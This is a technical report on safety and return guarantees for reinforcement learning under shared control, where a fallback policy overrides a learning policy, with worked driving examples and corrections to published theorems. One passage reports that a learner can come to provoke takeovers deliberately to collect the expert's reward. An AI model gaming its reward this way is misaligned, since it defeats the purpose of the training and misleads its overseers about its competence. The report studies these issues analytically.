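# Safety and reward guarantees for reinforcement learning under shared human-AI control

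## What shared control is and what a guarantee about it says

In shared control, a policy that is still learning operates a system together with a second policy that can take over from it. Engineers use this arrangement to make reinforcement learning safer on systems such as cars and surgical robots. A reinforcement learning program improves by acting and adjusting to the reward that follows, so it has to try actions whose consequences it does not yet know, and some of those actions can do damage. The second policy may be a human supervisor, an older policy that works tolerably well, or a controller that can only brake.

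*Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses driving lessons as its model. The pupil drives while the instructor watches. When a situation turns risky, the instructor takes over and drives the car out of danger. This prevents an accident and shows the pupil how to handle the kind of situation that the pupil's own driving leads to. Earlier schemes used the human less, only to give advice, grade finished drives, or end the drive when danger appeared.

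The pupil is the learner (written π_l) and the instructor is the fallback (π_f). An override rule determines whose action the car carries out at each step, and the resulting driving is the combined policy (π_c). Papers also call the learner a student, agent or novice, and the fallback a teacher, expert, guardian or backup policy. These names can mislead readers about competence. For example, Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023) call their fallback a teacher but assume nothing about how well it drives in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*.

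### The formal model

Nearly all the theorems model the world as a Markov decision process, which Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues explain in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2022). At each step the system is in some state s, and a policy π picks an action a with probability π(a|s). The action brings a reward r(s, a) and moves the system to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. For a car, the state might be the position and speed of the car and the traffic around it, the action a setting of the wheel and pedals, and the reward the distance covered.

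The value of a state under a policy is the average total of future reward for a system that starts there and follows the policy, with each later reward shrunk by a further factor γ, a number below 1:

V_π(s) = average of r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + …

The policy's return, J(π), is the average of V_π over the possible starting states. Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite. Agarwal and colleagues point out that V_π is also the average total undiscounted reward from a run that ends with probability 1−γ after every step. The average length of such a run, 1/(1−γ), is the effective horizon, which is 100 steps when γ = 0.99. At that γ, a reward 100 steps ahead keeps 37 percent of its weight, and one 500 steps ahead keeps 0.7 percent.

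This report compares the theorems on one reference case, with γ = 0.99, the value Xue and colleagues used in their experiments, and a fallback that earns 1 on every step. The fallback's return is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100, so each unit of lost return is 1% of what the fallback earns. Rewards above 1 have to be possible, or no learner could improve on this fallback. The driving environment of Xue and colleagues has a horizon of 2,000 steps, but a guarantee discounted at this rate places almost no weight on anything after the first 500.

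Two more quantities measure single actions. The action value Q_f(s, a) is the return from taking action a now and leaving everything afterwards to the fallback:

Q_f(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (average of V_f over the next state)

The advantage is the difference this one action makes: A_f(s, a) = Q_f(s, a) − V_f(s). Suppose the instructor's value at a junction is 100, and Q_f for running the amber light is 98. The advantage of running the light is then −2. Much of what follows depends on the fact that the advantage always averages to zero over the actions the fallback itself would take. This is because V_f is by definition the average of Q_f over those actions.

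The combined policy comes in two versions. In one, the learner proposes an action and the rule inspects it. A permitted action goes through, and a blocked one gives way to a fresh choice by the fallback. Peng and colleagues write the result as

π_c(a|s) = π_l(a|s), if the rule permits a (otherwise 0), + b(s) × π_f(a|s)

where b(s) is the probability that the learner proposes something blocked. (Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, use the same construction but print the weight as one minus that probability. This must be a slip, since the probabilities would not then add up to 1.) Say that in some state the pupil brakes with probability 0.5, steers left with 0.3 and accelerates with 0.2, and that the rule blocks accelerating. The instructor would brake with probability 0.9 and do each of the other two with 0.05. The combined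 policy brakes with probability 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.68, steers left with 0.31 and accelerates with 0.01. The last number is not zero, because nobody overrides the instructor.

Xue and colleagues switch by state instead. Their rule uses the state and the learner's full distribution of actions there to decide which party controls the step. If the pupil in the example keeps control, the car accelerates with the full probability of 0.2. Such a rule can limit how bad the learner's actions are on average in a state, but it does not stop an individual bad action.

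### Four kinds of guarantee

The most familiar guarantee is a bound on the probability that the system ever enters a state marked unsafe. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) observe in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a small risk that recurs at every step becomes a certainty given enough time, so they often work with a fixed number of steps, such as the length of a mission or the life of a battery. A car with a one-in-a-thousand chance of crashing at each step has a 9.5 percent chance of crashing within 100 steps and a 63 percent chance within 1,000.

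Wagener and colleagues use discounting to choose the horizon. They treat failure as permanent, assign a cost of 1 when it happens and 0 afterwards, and prove that the discounted expected cost equals a weighted average of the failure probabilities over all horizons. If discounting is interpreted as runs ending at random, the discounted expected cost is the probability of failing before the run ends. For the car just described, with γ = 0.99, that is about 9 percent.

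Peng and colleagues add up the discounted chance of an unsafe action over all steps and call the total the "expected cumulative probability of failure", but it is an expected discounted count of unsafe actions. In the reference case, a car that did something unsafe at every step would have a total of 100, and a fallback that errs on one step in a thousand adds 0.1 by itself. An upper limit of 5 on this total is vacuous if read as a bound on a probability, because no probability exceeds 1.

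A limit on the expected number of unsafe steps still limits the probability of failure, since the chance of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed the average number of them. But a low probability of failure does not guarantee an equally low expected count. A car that has a 1 percent chance of leaving the road, and stays off it for 50 steps when it does, averages half an unsafe step per run. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the relation for runs of fixed length and finds that discounting loosens it, because late failures count for less. Over about 100 steps at γ = 0.99, the paper's correction factor is roughly 1.7, so a constraint meant to keep the failure probability below 1 percent guarantees only that it stays below about 1.7 percent, unless the designer tightens the constraint in advance.

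A guarantee about reward needs a baseline, and the most convenient one is the fallback. Such a return floor has the form J(π_c) ≥ J(π_f) − allowance. In the reference case, where the fallback earns 100, an allowance of 10 means that the combined policy earns at least 90. This floor is useful when the fallback is a decent driver whose performance should be preserved while the learner practises, but it is worth little when the fallback is an emergency measure. In one experiment by Wagener and colleagues, the fallback only slows a small robot to a stop, so a guarantee that the robot will earn nearly as much as it would by stopping is not reassuring.

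For such cases one wants a floor relative to the best safe policy, and Wagener and colleagues prove one for the policy that their method finally returns. Its return falls short of that of any comparison policy, including the best safe one, by at most

2P/(1−γ) + ε

where ε measures how far training stopped short of the best result, and P is the discounted probability that the comparison policy would itself have set off the override rule. The price is understandable: a rule that keeps the learner out of certain situations also keeps it from learning whatever the best policy earns there. The factor in front is large, though. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, as they assume, a P of 5 percent costs up to 10 out of a possible 100. At a P of 50 percent the allowance reaches 100 and the floor is vacuous.

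The strictest guarantee about reward requires that, after any number of learning steps, the total reward so far be at least, say, 90 percent of what the fallback would have collected by then. In the reference case, that means at least 45 after 50 steps and 900 after 1,000, without discounting. A floor on the discounted return is much less strict. A learner that earns nothing for ten steps and 1 per step from then on has a discounted return of 90.4, which meets a return floor of 90, but it violates the floor on the running total at its first step.

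### What decides the worth of a theorem

Two theorems with the same numerical limit can offer very different protection, partly because one may limit the average cost across runs and the other the cost of every run. A limit of 1 on expected cost permits 99 runs with zero cost and one with a cost of 100. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that its constraint limits expected cost and does not cap the cost of each realised run. The "high probability" in its theorem refers to randomness in the learning process, not to individual runs. With probability at least 1−2δ, every policy that the algorithm selects during training, and the one it returns, keeps its *average* cost within the limit.

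*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists a stricter formulation, in which the discounted cost of a run must stay below the limit with probability 1. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies constraints that must hold with probability 1 even during training. A guarantee that covers every run generally requires more knowledge of the environment. Shields, which use a model of the environment to block actions, can give an absolute guarantee, but Könighofer and colleagues stress that it is always relative to the model.

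It also matters whether a guarantee covers training. Wagener and colleagues complain that many standard methods for safe reinforcement learning end with a safe policy but guarantee nothing about the policies tried before it. That is acceptable in a simulator, but on a physical robot the crashes during training are real, and preventing them is the main reason to have a fallback.

The theorem describes the combined policy, so it can hold even when the learner would perform badly alone. If the rule blocks everything the learner proposes, the combined policy is simply the fallback. Its return is 100, and every floor relative to the fallback holds with no margin, though the learner alone might drive the car into a ditch within seconds. Peng and colleagues warn that training can push the learner in this direction. Dangerous actions bring in the expert, whose driving earns high reward, so the learner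 comes to provoke takeovers and cannot finish the task alone. They counter this by limiting how often takeovers may occur. Xue and colleagues prove a separate bound for the learner alone, in which the effective horizon is squared, giving 10,000 instead of 100 in the reference case.

These last two questions are separate, even though the fallback is usually removed after training. A shield can stay in place for the life of the system, and then a theorem about the combined policy is the one that matters both during and after training.

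### The performance difference lemma

Many of the lower bounds on return, and some of the safety bounds, are derived from an identity now called the performance difference lemma. Kakade and Langford (2002) stated it as a lemma in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, though Agarwal and colleagues note that earlier analyses had used it implicitly. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026), which applies the lemma to imitation learning, traces it to work by Howard in 1960.

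Take any two policies, π_1 and π_2, and write V_2 and A_2 for the value and advantage under π_2. Then

J(π_1) − J(π_2) = average, over runs of π_1, of A_2(s_0, a_0) + γ A_2(s_1, a_1) + γ² A_2(s_2, a_2) + …

When π_1 is in control, the advantage of each action is how much it gains or loses compared with letting π_2 take over at that step. The discounted sum of these advantages equals the difference in return between the two policies. This is not obvious, because each advantage is calculated as if π_2 took control from the next step on, even though π_1 stays in control throughout.

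The proof is a matter of cancellation, and *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) has a particularly short version of it. By the definition of the advantage, the term for step t is, on average,

A_2(s_t, a_t) = r_t + γ V_2(s_{t+1}) − V_2(s_t)

We multiply this by γ^t and sum over steps 0 to m. Each step t before m adds γ^(t+1) V_2(s_{t+1}), and the next step subtracts it. This leaves the discounted rewards, −V_2(s_0), and γ^(m+1) V_2(s_{m+1}). The last term goes to zero as m grows, because values are bounded and γ is below 1. The rewards came from a run of π_1, so their discounted sum averages to J(π_1), and V_2(s_0) averages to J(π_2). The total therefore averages to J(π_1) − J(π_2), as claimed.

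Since the weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1−γ), one can also write the gap as the effective horizon times a weighted average advantage. In the reference case, a policy whose actions are on average 0.1 worse than the fallback's loses 10 in return. (Readers who go back to Kakade and Langford will find different constants. They multiply all values by 1−γ, so the reference fallback would have a return of 1 there.)

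A car with two states illustrates the lemma. In the lane, holding course earns 1 and keeps the car there. Cutting the corner earns 1.5 but puts the car on the verge, where it can only steer back to the lane, earning 0. The instructor always holds course in the lane, so with a discount factor of 0.99, V_f is 100 in the lane and 0 + 0.99 × 100 = 99 on the verge. Cutting the corner has an action value of 1.5 + 0.99 × 99 = 99.51 and an advantage of −0.49. Steering back has an advantage of 0, since the instructor would do the same.

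If the pupil drives alone and cuts at every opportunity, the car alternates between lane and verge and earns 1.5, 0, 1.5, 0, and so on. The return is 1.5/(1 − 0.99²) = 75.4, which is 24.6 below the instructor's. The lemma gives the same difference, since the advantage is −0.49 on every second step and the discounted sum is −0.49/(1 − 0.99²) = −24.6.

Adding up the same advantages along the *instructor's* path, which never leaves the lane, would give a loss of 0.49 at every step and 49 in total, twice the true figure. If the reward for cutting were 2.5, its advantage would be +0.51, and the pupil would outperform the instructor by 25.6. An override rule that forced the pupil to copy the instructor would then lose that gain.

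Suppose next that the instructor stays in the car and overrides half of the cuts, chosen at random. The combined policy's return is 83.6, so the loss falls from 24.6 to 16.4. By the lemma, this loss comes from the 33.4 discounted cuts the car makes on average, each of which adds 0.49. The steps on which the instructor takes over add nothing to the loss.

That last observation holds in general, and it makes the lemma useful for shared control. When π_1 is the combined policy and π_2 is the fallback, the advantage averages to zero wherever the fallback acts, so the entire difference between J(π_c) and J(π_f) comes from the learner's actions that the rule let through. Limiting how bad those actions can be is enough to prove a return floor. For instance, capping each step's expected loss at τ caps the total loss at 100τ in the reference case. If a cost for failure replaces the reward, the same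 sum gives the difference in risk. Wagener and colleagues use this to show that if the rule permits only actions no riskier than the fallback's, the combined policy is at least as safe as the fallback from the starting state, even if the fallback is no help in some other states.

The lemma is exact, but applying it requires the advantages A_f in the states that the combined policy visits, and a learner that explores will reach states that the fallback would never reach on its own. In most applications, A_f has to be estimated. Xue and colleagues learn their estimate from runs of the fallback, and they acknowledge that it may be inaccurate in states those runs did not cover.

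## Overriding actions the fallback would rarely take

The simplest override rule avoids estimating advantages altogether. A fallback that is itself a trained policy assigns a probability to every action, and an action that a competent driver would almost never take is probably a bad one. Peng and colleagues build their method, Expert Guided Policy Optimization (EGPO), on this idea. Their rule lets the learner's proposed action a through only if

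π_f(a|s) ≥ c

for a fixed threshold c. Otherwise the fallback draws an action of its own. The rule needs no reward, no value estimate and no list of dangers, but it treats everything unusual as dangerous. The instructor in the earlier example would accelerate with probability 0.05 and steer left with probability 0.05. A threshold of 0.06 therefore blocks both, even if steering left would do no harm.

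### The bound on failures

Peng and colleagues assume that in every state the fallback's own action is unsafe with probability at most e. Their theorem then limits the expected discounted count of unsafe actions under the combined policy:

count ≤ e/(1−γ) × (1 + 1/c + γK/(1−γ))

K is the size of the largest set of actions that the rule permits in any state. If steering and pedals each run from −1 to 1, the whole action space is a square of area 4, so K is at most 4. With γ = 0.99, e = 0.001, c = 0.05 and K = 4, the limit is 0.1 × (1 + 20 + 396) = 41.7. This limit gives no useful protection, since the possible maximum is 100 and the fallback alone would give at most 0.1.

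The appendix proof applies the performance difference lemma, replacing the reward with a cost of 1 for each unsafe action. As before, the steps on which the fallback acts drop out, leaving only the learner's permitted actions. The advantage of such an action is any failure it causes directly, plus the failures the fallback would go on to have from the next state, minus those it would have had from the current one. The subtracted term can only lower the total, so the proof discards it.

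For the direct failures, let U be the total area of the unsafe actions in the permitted set. The fallback gives each of them a density of at least c, so it errs with probability at least cU. Since it errs with probability at most e, U is at most e/c, or 0.02 in the example. For the later failures, the fallback's count from any state is at most 0.1, or 0.099 after one step of discounting. The proof multiplies this by the size of the permitted set to get 0.396. The two parts total 0.416 per step, or 41.6 over the effective horizon. Adding the fallback's own 0.1 gives 41.7.

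About 95 percent of that total comes from the later failures, and most of it is an overcount. The learner takes only one action per step, so the average of the later failures over its actions cannot exceed 0.099, however many actions the rule permits. With that correction the limit falls to 12. In fact the later failures need not appear at all. Since the assumption about e covers every state, one can count failures step by step: at most 0.02 from the learner and 0.001 from the fallback, wherever the car happens to be. That gives

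count ≤ e/(1−γ) × (1 + 1/c)

or 2.1 in the example, without the lemma and without the squared horizon. Xue and colleagues cite the squared horizon in EGPO's theorem as a disadvantage of rules that compare actions. For failure counts, though, it comes from the proof and not from the rule.

### Continuous actions

All these versions of the bound have the same gap in their proof. The probability that the learner takes an unsafe action is the integral of its density π_l(a|s) over the unsafe permitted actions. The proof replaces this density with 1, which leaves the area of that set of actions. But steering angles and pedal positions are continuous, and a density over continuous actions can exceed 1, so the area may not be an upper bound on the probability.

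As stated, the theorem is false for continuous actions. It needs the further assumption that the learner's density never exceeds 1. Suppose one control runs from 0 to 1, the fallback picks its setting uniformly, and an interval of width 0.001 is unsafe. The fallback then errs with probability 0.001, its density is 1 everywhere, and the rule with c = 0.05 permits every action. K is 1, so the theorem's bound is 12 failures. But a learner that always picks a setting inside the unsafe interval has a density of 1,000 there, fails at every step and reaches 100 failures.

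The shorter bound can be repaired by replacing 1/c with M/c, where M is the learner's largest density. But M rises as the learner's action distribution narrows. For a normal distribution over steering and pedals with the same spread in each, the peak density passes 1 once the standard deviation drops below 0.4. At a standard deviation of 0.05 it is about 64, and the limit becomes 127, which is vacuous. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) gives a continuous-action proof in which the constant relating the learner's actions to those of a normally distributed backup policy is proportional to the learner's maximum density. That constant also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the square of the action range divided by the backup's spread.

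With a finite set of actions, the rule is much safer than its theorem guarantees. If an unsafe action had a probability of at least 0.05 under the fallback, the fallback would err at least 5 percent of the time, which contradicts e = 0.001. So the rule permits no unsafe actions, and the count stays below the fallback's own limit of 0.1. This holds when each action in a given state is either safe or unsafe, as Peng and colleagues assume. If an action's safety also depends on chance, a permitted action can fail with probability at most e/c, and the limit is 2.

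Densities also depend on units. Measuring steering from −100 to 100 instead of from −1 to 1 would shrink every density by a factor of 100, and a threshold of 0.05 might then block everything. A ratio of two densities doesn't depend on units. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) caps the ratio of a new policy's probability for an action to a safe policy's probability for it. In the slice example that ratio is 1,000. If the learner's ratio were capped at 5 and the fallback decided the remaining cases, the car would enter the slice with probability 0.006 per step and the count would be 0.6.

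Prinster and colleagues rescale the capped probabilities instead of giving the remainder to the fallback. Rescaling restores some of the excess probability, so a fixed cap would not limit the risk by itself. They choose the cap using data gathered by the safe policy, starting with the most cautious value and loosening it while a deliberately pessimistic estimate of risk stays within the user's tolerance. They prove that the expected loss is at most that tolerance plus a term for how much the chosen cap would shift if one data point were exchanged for another. With a tolerance of 0.1, losses between 0 and 1, and an average relative shift of 5 percent, the limit is 0.145. In one test, a small language model proposed sequences under constraints that imitate those of protein design. Without a cap, the share of infeasible proposals soon rose above 80 percent. A moderate cap kept that share under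 control and slightly improved the best designs.

That guarantee holds on average over situations and draws of the data, and Prinster and colleagues warn that it is less informative about an individual decision. It also requires situations to keep coming from the same distribution, which is a serious restriction for a car because the learner's actions change which states come next.

### EGPO on the road

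Peng and colleagues tested EGPO in MetaDrive, a simulator that generates road layouts and traffic. They trained on 100 scenes and tested on 50 others, using five random seeds and about 200,000 steps (11 hours of driving) per run. Each collision with a vehicle, cone or warning triangle counted as one safety violation. The fallback was a policy they had already trained at length, with extra penalties for dangerous actions.

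During training, the cost stayed close to zero, below the fallback's. On the test scenes, the EGPO learner drove without the fallback and reached its destination in 85 percent of runs, at a cost of 0.56 per run. The fallback reached its destination in 86 percent of runs, at a cost of 1.26. Soft actor-critic, the standard algorithm underneath EGPO, reached 68 percent at a cost of 8.68 when it had only a collision penalty and no fallback. A learner that imitated recorded drives of the fallback had the lowest cost, 0.13, but it drove at 15 km/h, compared with EGPO's 27.5, and finished only 57 percent of its runs.

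These are good results, but the theorem explains little of them. The test figures describe the learner alone, which the theorem does not cover, and the training figures are far below the theorem's bound. The fallback's record also suggests that e = 0.001 is optimistic. It averaged 1.26 collisions in runs of at most 1,500 steps, so its average error rate is at least 0.00084 per step, and e is its error rate in the *worst* state. If a learner can bring the car within one metre of a stationary lorry at full speed, every action there is unsafe, so e is 1 and the bound is vacuous.

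Peng and colleagues also tested two weaker fallbacks, with success rates of 60 and 30 percent, taken from earlier stages of the expert's training. Cost during training was lower with better fallbacks. They take this as empirical support for their theorem, but one would expect the same result from almost any arrangement in which the fallback sometimes drives. The learner's return was also lower with the weaker fallbacks, and they suspect that an immature policy intervenes chaotically and confuses the learner.

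The threshold involves a similar trade-off. A higher c tightens the bound, but raising c above 0.05 reduced the learner's performance because the learner had less freedom to explore. The probability test outperformed a hand-written rule that took over whenever the car came too close to another vehicle or the road's edge. With that rule, the learner completed only 57 percent of its test runs. The designers could not list every dangerous situation, and the fallback's probabilities covered some they had missed.

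### Bounds on return

Xue and colleagues analyse a relative of this rule that switches by state. The fallback takes control when

average of log π_l(a|s) over the fallback's actions a < ℓ

where ℓ is a threshold. (They require it to be positive, but with finitely many actions this would hand every state to the fallback, because the logarithm of a probability is never above zero.) EGPO measures how likely the learner's action is under the fallback, whereas this rule measures how likely the fallback's actions are under the learner. The difference matters for safety. Say that the instructor always brakes in some state, and the pupil brakes with probability 0.6 and accelerates with 0.4. With ℓ = log 0.5 the pupil keeps control and accelerates four times in ten. EGPO would block every one of those attempts.

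For this rule, their Theorem 3.3 bounds the return from both sides:

J(π_f) − D ≤ J(π_c) ≤ J(π_f) + D, with D = √2 (1−w) R_max √(H−ℓ) / (1−γ)²

R_max is the largest possible reward. H is the fallback's average entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads its choices. H is 0 if the fallback always does the same thing and log 5, or 1.61, if it picks evenly among five actions. The weight w is the share of overrides, with each state weighted by how much the two policies differ there.

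The proof starts from an inequality that Xue and colleagues take from earlier work on imitation learning. The same inequality follows from the performance difference lemma, which writes the gap in return between two policies as the effective horizon times the average advantage. If the policies choose differently with some small probability, the average advantage is at most about that probability times the most a single action can change the return. A rule that compares only probabilities doesn't measure how much an action changes the return, so the proof must use the worst case, R_max/(1−γ). The horizon therefore enters the bound twice, once for the number of steps and once for the largest loss a single action can cause.

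Losses of this size can really occur. Let a learner match the reference fallback except that, on one step in a thousand, it drives into a ditch and earns nothing from then on. Its return is 90.9. A difference of 0.001 per step has cost 9.1, close to 0.001 × 10,000. (The inequality that Xue and colleagues use gives 18.2 here, because its constant is twice as large as it needs to be.)

If rewards go up to 2 in the reference case, guaranteeing a loss of at most 10 therefore requires that the two policies differ on no more than about one action in 2,000, even with the better constant. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026), which compresses a trained policy into a readable list of rules, has the same squared factor, (1−γ)², in its theorem. If the rules disagree with the trained policy on a share ε of states, they lose at most 2R_max ε/(1−γ)². At γ = 0.99, disagreement on 1 percent of states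 gives a limit of 200R_max, twice the largest possible return.

The remaining steps of the proof contain two errors. The first is the sign of the entropy term. The proof measures the difference between the policies by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log π_f − log π_l over the fallback's actions. The average of log π_f is −H, where H is the fallback's entropy, and the average of log π_l is at least ℓ where the learner keeps control. The divergence is therefore at most −H − ℓ, not H − ℓ as printed. For a fallback that chooses evenly between two actions, H is 0.693, so with ℓ = −0.7 the correct expression is 0.007 and the printed one is 1.39.

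For a finite set of actions, entropy is never negative, so this slip alone only loosens the bound. For densities, entropy can be negative, and then the printed expression is too small. At a fixed threshold, a fallback with higher entropy makes the gap in return smaller, because the learner has to match a more varied fallback more closely to keep control. Because of the slip, Xue and colleagues say that higher entropy allows a larger gap.

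The second error is in the factor 1−w. The proof takes this factor out first and then applies the limit on divergence to all states, but the limit holds only in states where the learner acts. In the others the fallback has taken over precisely because the policies differ too much. The correct factor is one minus the plain share of overridden steps. Suppose that the fallback takes over on 10 percent of steps, where the policies differ completely (a distance of 2), and that their distance on the rest is 0.1. Then w is 0.69, and the printed factor is 0.31 where it should be 0.9. With both corrections,

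D = √2 (1−u) R_max √(−H−ℓ) / (1−γ)²

where u is the plain share and H averages only over states in which the learner has control.

### Why a mediocre fallback holds the pair back

Xue and colleagues worry about the upper bound, since a combined policy that has to resemble its fallback cannot be much better. With D in the hundreds or thousands, the inequality does not enforce this limit in practice, but the override rule itself can. In their example, a car is behind a slow vehicle, and the learner tries to overtake while the fallback would usually follow. Each time the learner pulls out, its action differs from the fallback's, so the fallback takes over and keeps the car behind the slow vehicle, and the learner never observes the reward for overtaking.

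EGPO's rule has the same effect. If the fallback would change lanes with probability 0.01 and c is 0.05, the rule blocks every attempt by the learner, so the car changes lanes only when the fallback chooses to. The rule blocks both an overtaking manoeuvre and a swerve into the barrier because the fallback rarely takes either action.

In MetaDrive, Xue and colleagues paired EGPO with fallbacks of high, medium and low ability. With the weaker two, the learner stayed near the fallback's level of performance, and the override rate remained high. EGPO also did very badly when the fallback came from soft actor-critic and varied its actions less, because even small departures from those actions had a low probability. Of the methods compared, EGPO was the best at balancing a pendulum, a task with a single control, where a good action is never far from the fallback's, but it struggled with simulated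 hopping and walking.

The learner has more freedom if the fallback overrides it for being in danger rather than for taking actions the fallback would rarely take. In *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) train a car to change lanes on a motorway, with a fallback trained on a simpler task that rewarded it only for moving. The learner incurs a cost that measures how far the gap to a nearby vehicle falls short of 1.2 seconds. Once this cost exceeds a threshold, the fallback takes over for the rest of the run. The threshold rises as overrides become less frequent, which gives the learner more freedom.

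Their theorem adapts the bound of Xue and colleagues. It assumes that the learner gives every action a probability of at least δ in every state, and replaces √(H−ℓ) with √(−log δ). This avoids both errors, because dropping the entropy is harmless once its sign is right, and the factor 1−w is valid now that the limit on divergence holds in every state. But the car has five actions, so δ can be at most 0.2, and only if the learner chooses uniformly at random. Even then, at the γ of 0.99 that Huang and colleagues use, D is about 17,900 × (1−w) × R_max, while no return can exceed 100R_max. The bound is therefore vacuous unless w is above 99.4 percent, although the method is meant to make overrides rare.

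The analysis by Huang and colleagues describes only how far the combined policy's return can move from the fallback's. They state that it does not prove steady improvement or that the car will satisfy its safety constraint.

In the experiments with simulated medium traffic, the fallback alone scored 30.4 and crashed in 1 percent of runs. The learner trained with the new method scored 47.3 with the same crash rate, a higher speed and less than half the cost. A learner trained with EGPO scored 44.6 and crashed in 3 percent of runs. In traffic replayed from recordings of a California highway, the crash rates rose to 9 percent for the new method and 11 percent for EGPO.

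Rarity can still indicate where help is needed. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *UOPD*, use this signal with language models that carry out tasks over many turns. A larger model replaces a smaller one's action when it has low confidence in that action. In simulated household tasks, a single replacement at a low-confidence step raised the smaller model's success rate from about 14 to 26 percent, compared with 16 percent for a replacement at a random step.

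Zhang and colleagues' theorem compares the combined policy with the learner acting alone. The gain in return from the overrides is the sum of the gains from each replaced action, where each gain is how much better the fallback's action was than the learner's, assuming the learner continues alone afterwards. This holds for any override rule. To get a guarantee, they assume that the replacements help by some minimum amount on average. The combined policy then does at least as well as the learner would alone, but it may still do much worse than the fallback.

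## Overriding actions worth much less than the fallback's

To tell an overtaking manoeuvre from a swerve into the barrier, Xue and colleagues designed Teacher-Student Shared Control (TS2C), which judges the learner's actions by their action value Q_f. The fallback takes over in state s when

V_f(s) − (average of Q_f(s, a) over the learner's actions a) > τ

The left side is the return lost by letting the learner drive for one step. In the reference case V_f is 100, so with τ = 0.1 the learner keeps control as long as that step leaves an expected return of at least 99.9.

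The rule averages over the learner's actions, so even the learner that drives into a ditch on one step in a thousand keeps control. The penalty for the ditch is 100, which averages to only 0.1 per step.

### The return floor

The floor follows from the performance difference lemma. We define g(s) as the advantage A_f(s, a) averaged over the learner's actions. Since g(s) is the negative of the rule's left side, the fallback takes over when g(s) is below −τ.

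By the lemma, only the learner's steps contribute to the difference in return:

J(π_c) − J(π_f) = average, over runs of π_c, of the sum of γ^t g(s_t) over the steps t on which the learner has control

The learner has control only where g(s) is at least −τ, so each term in the sum is at least −τγ^t. The weights γ^t add up to 1/(1−γ) if the learner controls every step, and to less otherwise. Therefore

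J(π_c) ≥ J(π_f) − τ/(1−γ)

With τ = 0.1, the allowance is 10 and the floor is 90. τ alone can't guarantee a higher floor, because a learner that earns 0.9 instead of 1 on every step keeps control and has a return of exactly 90. The effective horizon appears once in this bound and twice in the bound for probability-based overrides, because τ already limits the long-term effect of each action and no worst-case assumption about that effect is needed.

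The derivation puts no upper limit on J(π_c). The rule restricts how negative g(s) can be but not how positive, so every gain the learner finds counts in full toward J(π_c).

The rule can still hold a good learner back, as a simplified version of the overtaking example shows. Following the slow vehicle earns 1 per step. Pulling out earns 0.8, and driving on in the other lane earns 1.5 per step. If the fallback were in the other lane, it would move back, earning 0.8, and then follow the slow vehicle again. V_f is therefore 100 behind the vehicle and 0.8 + 0.99 × 100 = 99.8 in the other lane. Pulling out is worth 0.8 + 0.99 × 99.8 = 99.6, so its advantage is −0.4. Staying out has an advantage of +0.5. A learner that pulls out and stays out gets a return of 149.3, almost 50% more than the fallback's 100.

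With τ = 0.4 the learner is allowed to pull out. With τ = 0.1 the fallback stops any learner that is set on pulling out, because Q_f counts only what the *fallback* would gain from the move, which is nothing. A learner that pulls out only a quarter of the time would keep control, since its average loss is just under 0.1. But once it learned that overtaking earns more reward and did it more often, the fallback would start to intervene. The threshold therefore has to be large enough to allow the temporary losses that a better plan requires. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.4 allows the learner to overtake but lowers the floor from 90 to 60.

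### Whether frequent overrides tighten the floor

In their main text, Xue and colleagues print a tighter floor:

J(π_c) ≥ J(π_f) − (1−w)τ/(1−γ)

Here w is again the share of overrides weighted by policy difference. The restatement in the paper's appendix omits the factor 1−w, but the proof below it still ends with that factor.

A small example shows that the factor does not follow. At each step, a car is on open road or at a junction with equal probability. In both, the fallback's action earns 1 and the only alternative earns 0. The learner picks the alternative with probability 0.1 on open road and always picks it at junctions. With τ = 0.1, the learner keeps control on open road, where its expected reward is exactly 0.1 per step below the fallback's, and the fallback takes over at every junction. The average reward is 0.9 on open road and 1 at junctions, so the combined policy returns 95.

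The distance between the two policies (the sum of the absolute differences in probability) is 0.2 on open road and 2 at junctions, so w is 2/2.2, or 0.91. The printed lower bound is then 99.1, but the true return is 4.1 below that.

Xue and colleagues make the same mistake here as in their theorem for probability-based overrides, and the same correction applies. The factor should be 1−u, where u is simply the share of overridden steps, discounted in this case. In the example, u is 0.5, so the floor is 95, which equals the true return. The factor makes little difference in practice, because they choose their thresholds so that the fallback takes over on fewer than 5 percent of steps, which leaves at least 95 percent of the allowance.

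### What the threshold permits on the road

In the driving experiments, Xue and colleagues use τ = 1.2 and γ = 0.99, which gives an allowance of 120. In the reference case the floor would be −20, which a car could meet by standing still. MetaDrive has its own reward scale, so the number needs converting before it applies there.

According to MetaDrive's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*, the default reward is 1 for each metre of progress, plus a speed bonus that reaches 0.1 per step at 80 km/h. Arriving earns 10, and crashing or leaving the road incurs a penalty of 5. Xue and colleagues describe a similar reward, but with 20 for arriving. One action in MetaDrive lasts 0.1 seconds in the settings of ALF, a reinforcement learning library. At 27.5 km/h, the EGPO learner's speed in its tests, a car therefore earns about 0.8 per step.

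Human driving gives a similar figure. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration*, recorded 100 human drives in MetaDrive that averaged a total reward of 377.5 over about 500 steps. That is roughly 0.75 per step, or a discounted return of about 75. With a fallback this good, the TS2C floor is −45, which is lower than the 0 a parked car earns. On the default scale, the floor is above zero only if the fallback averages more than 41 km/h.

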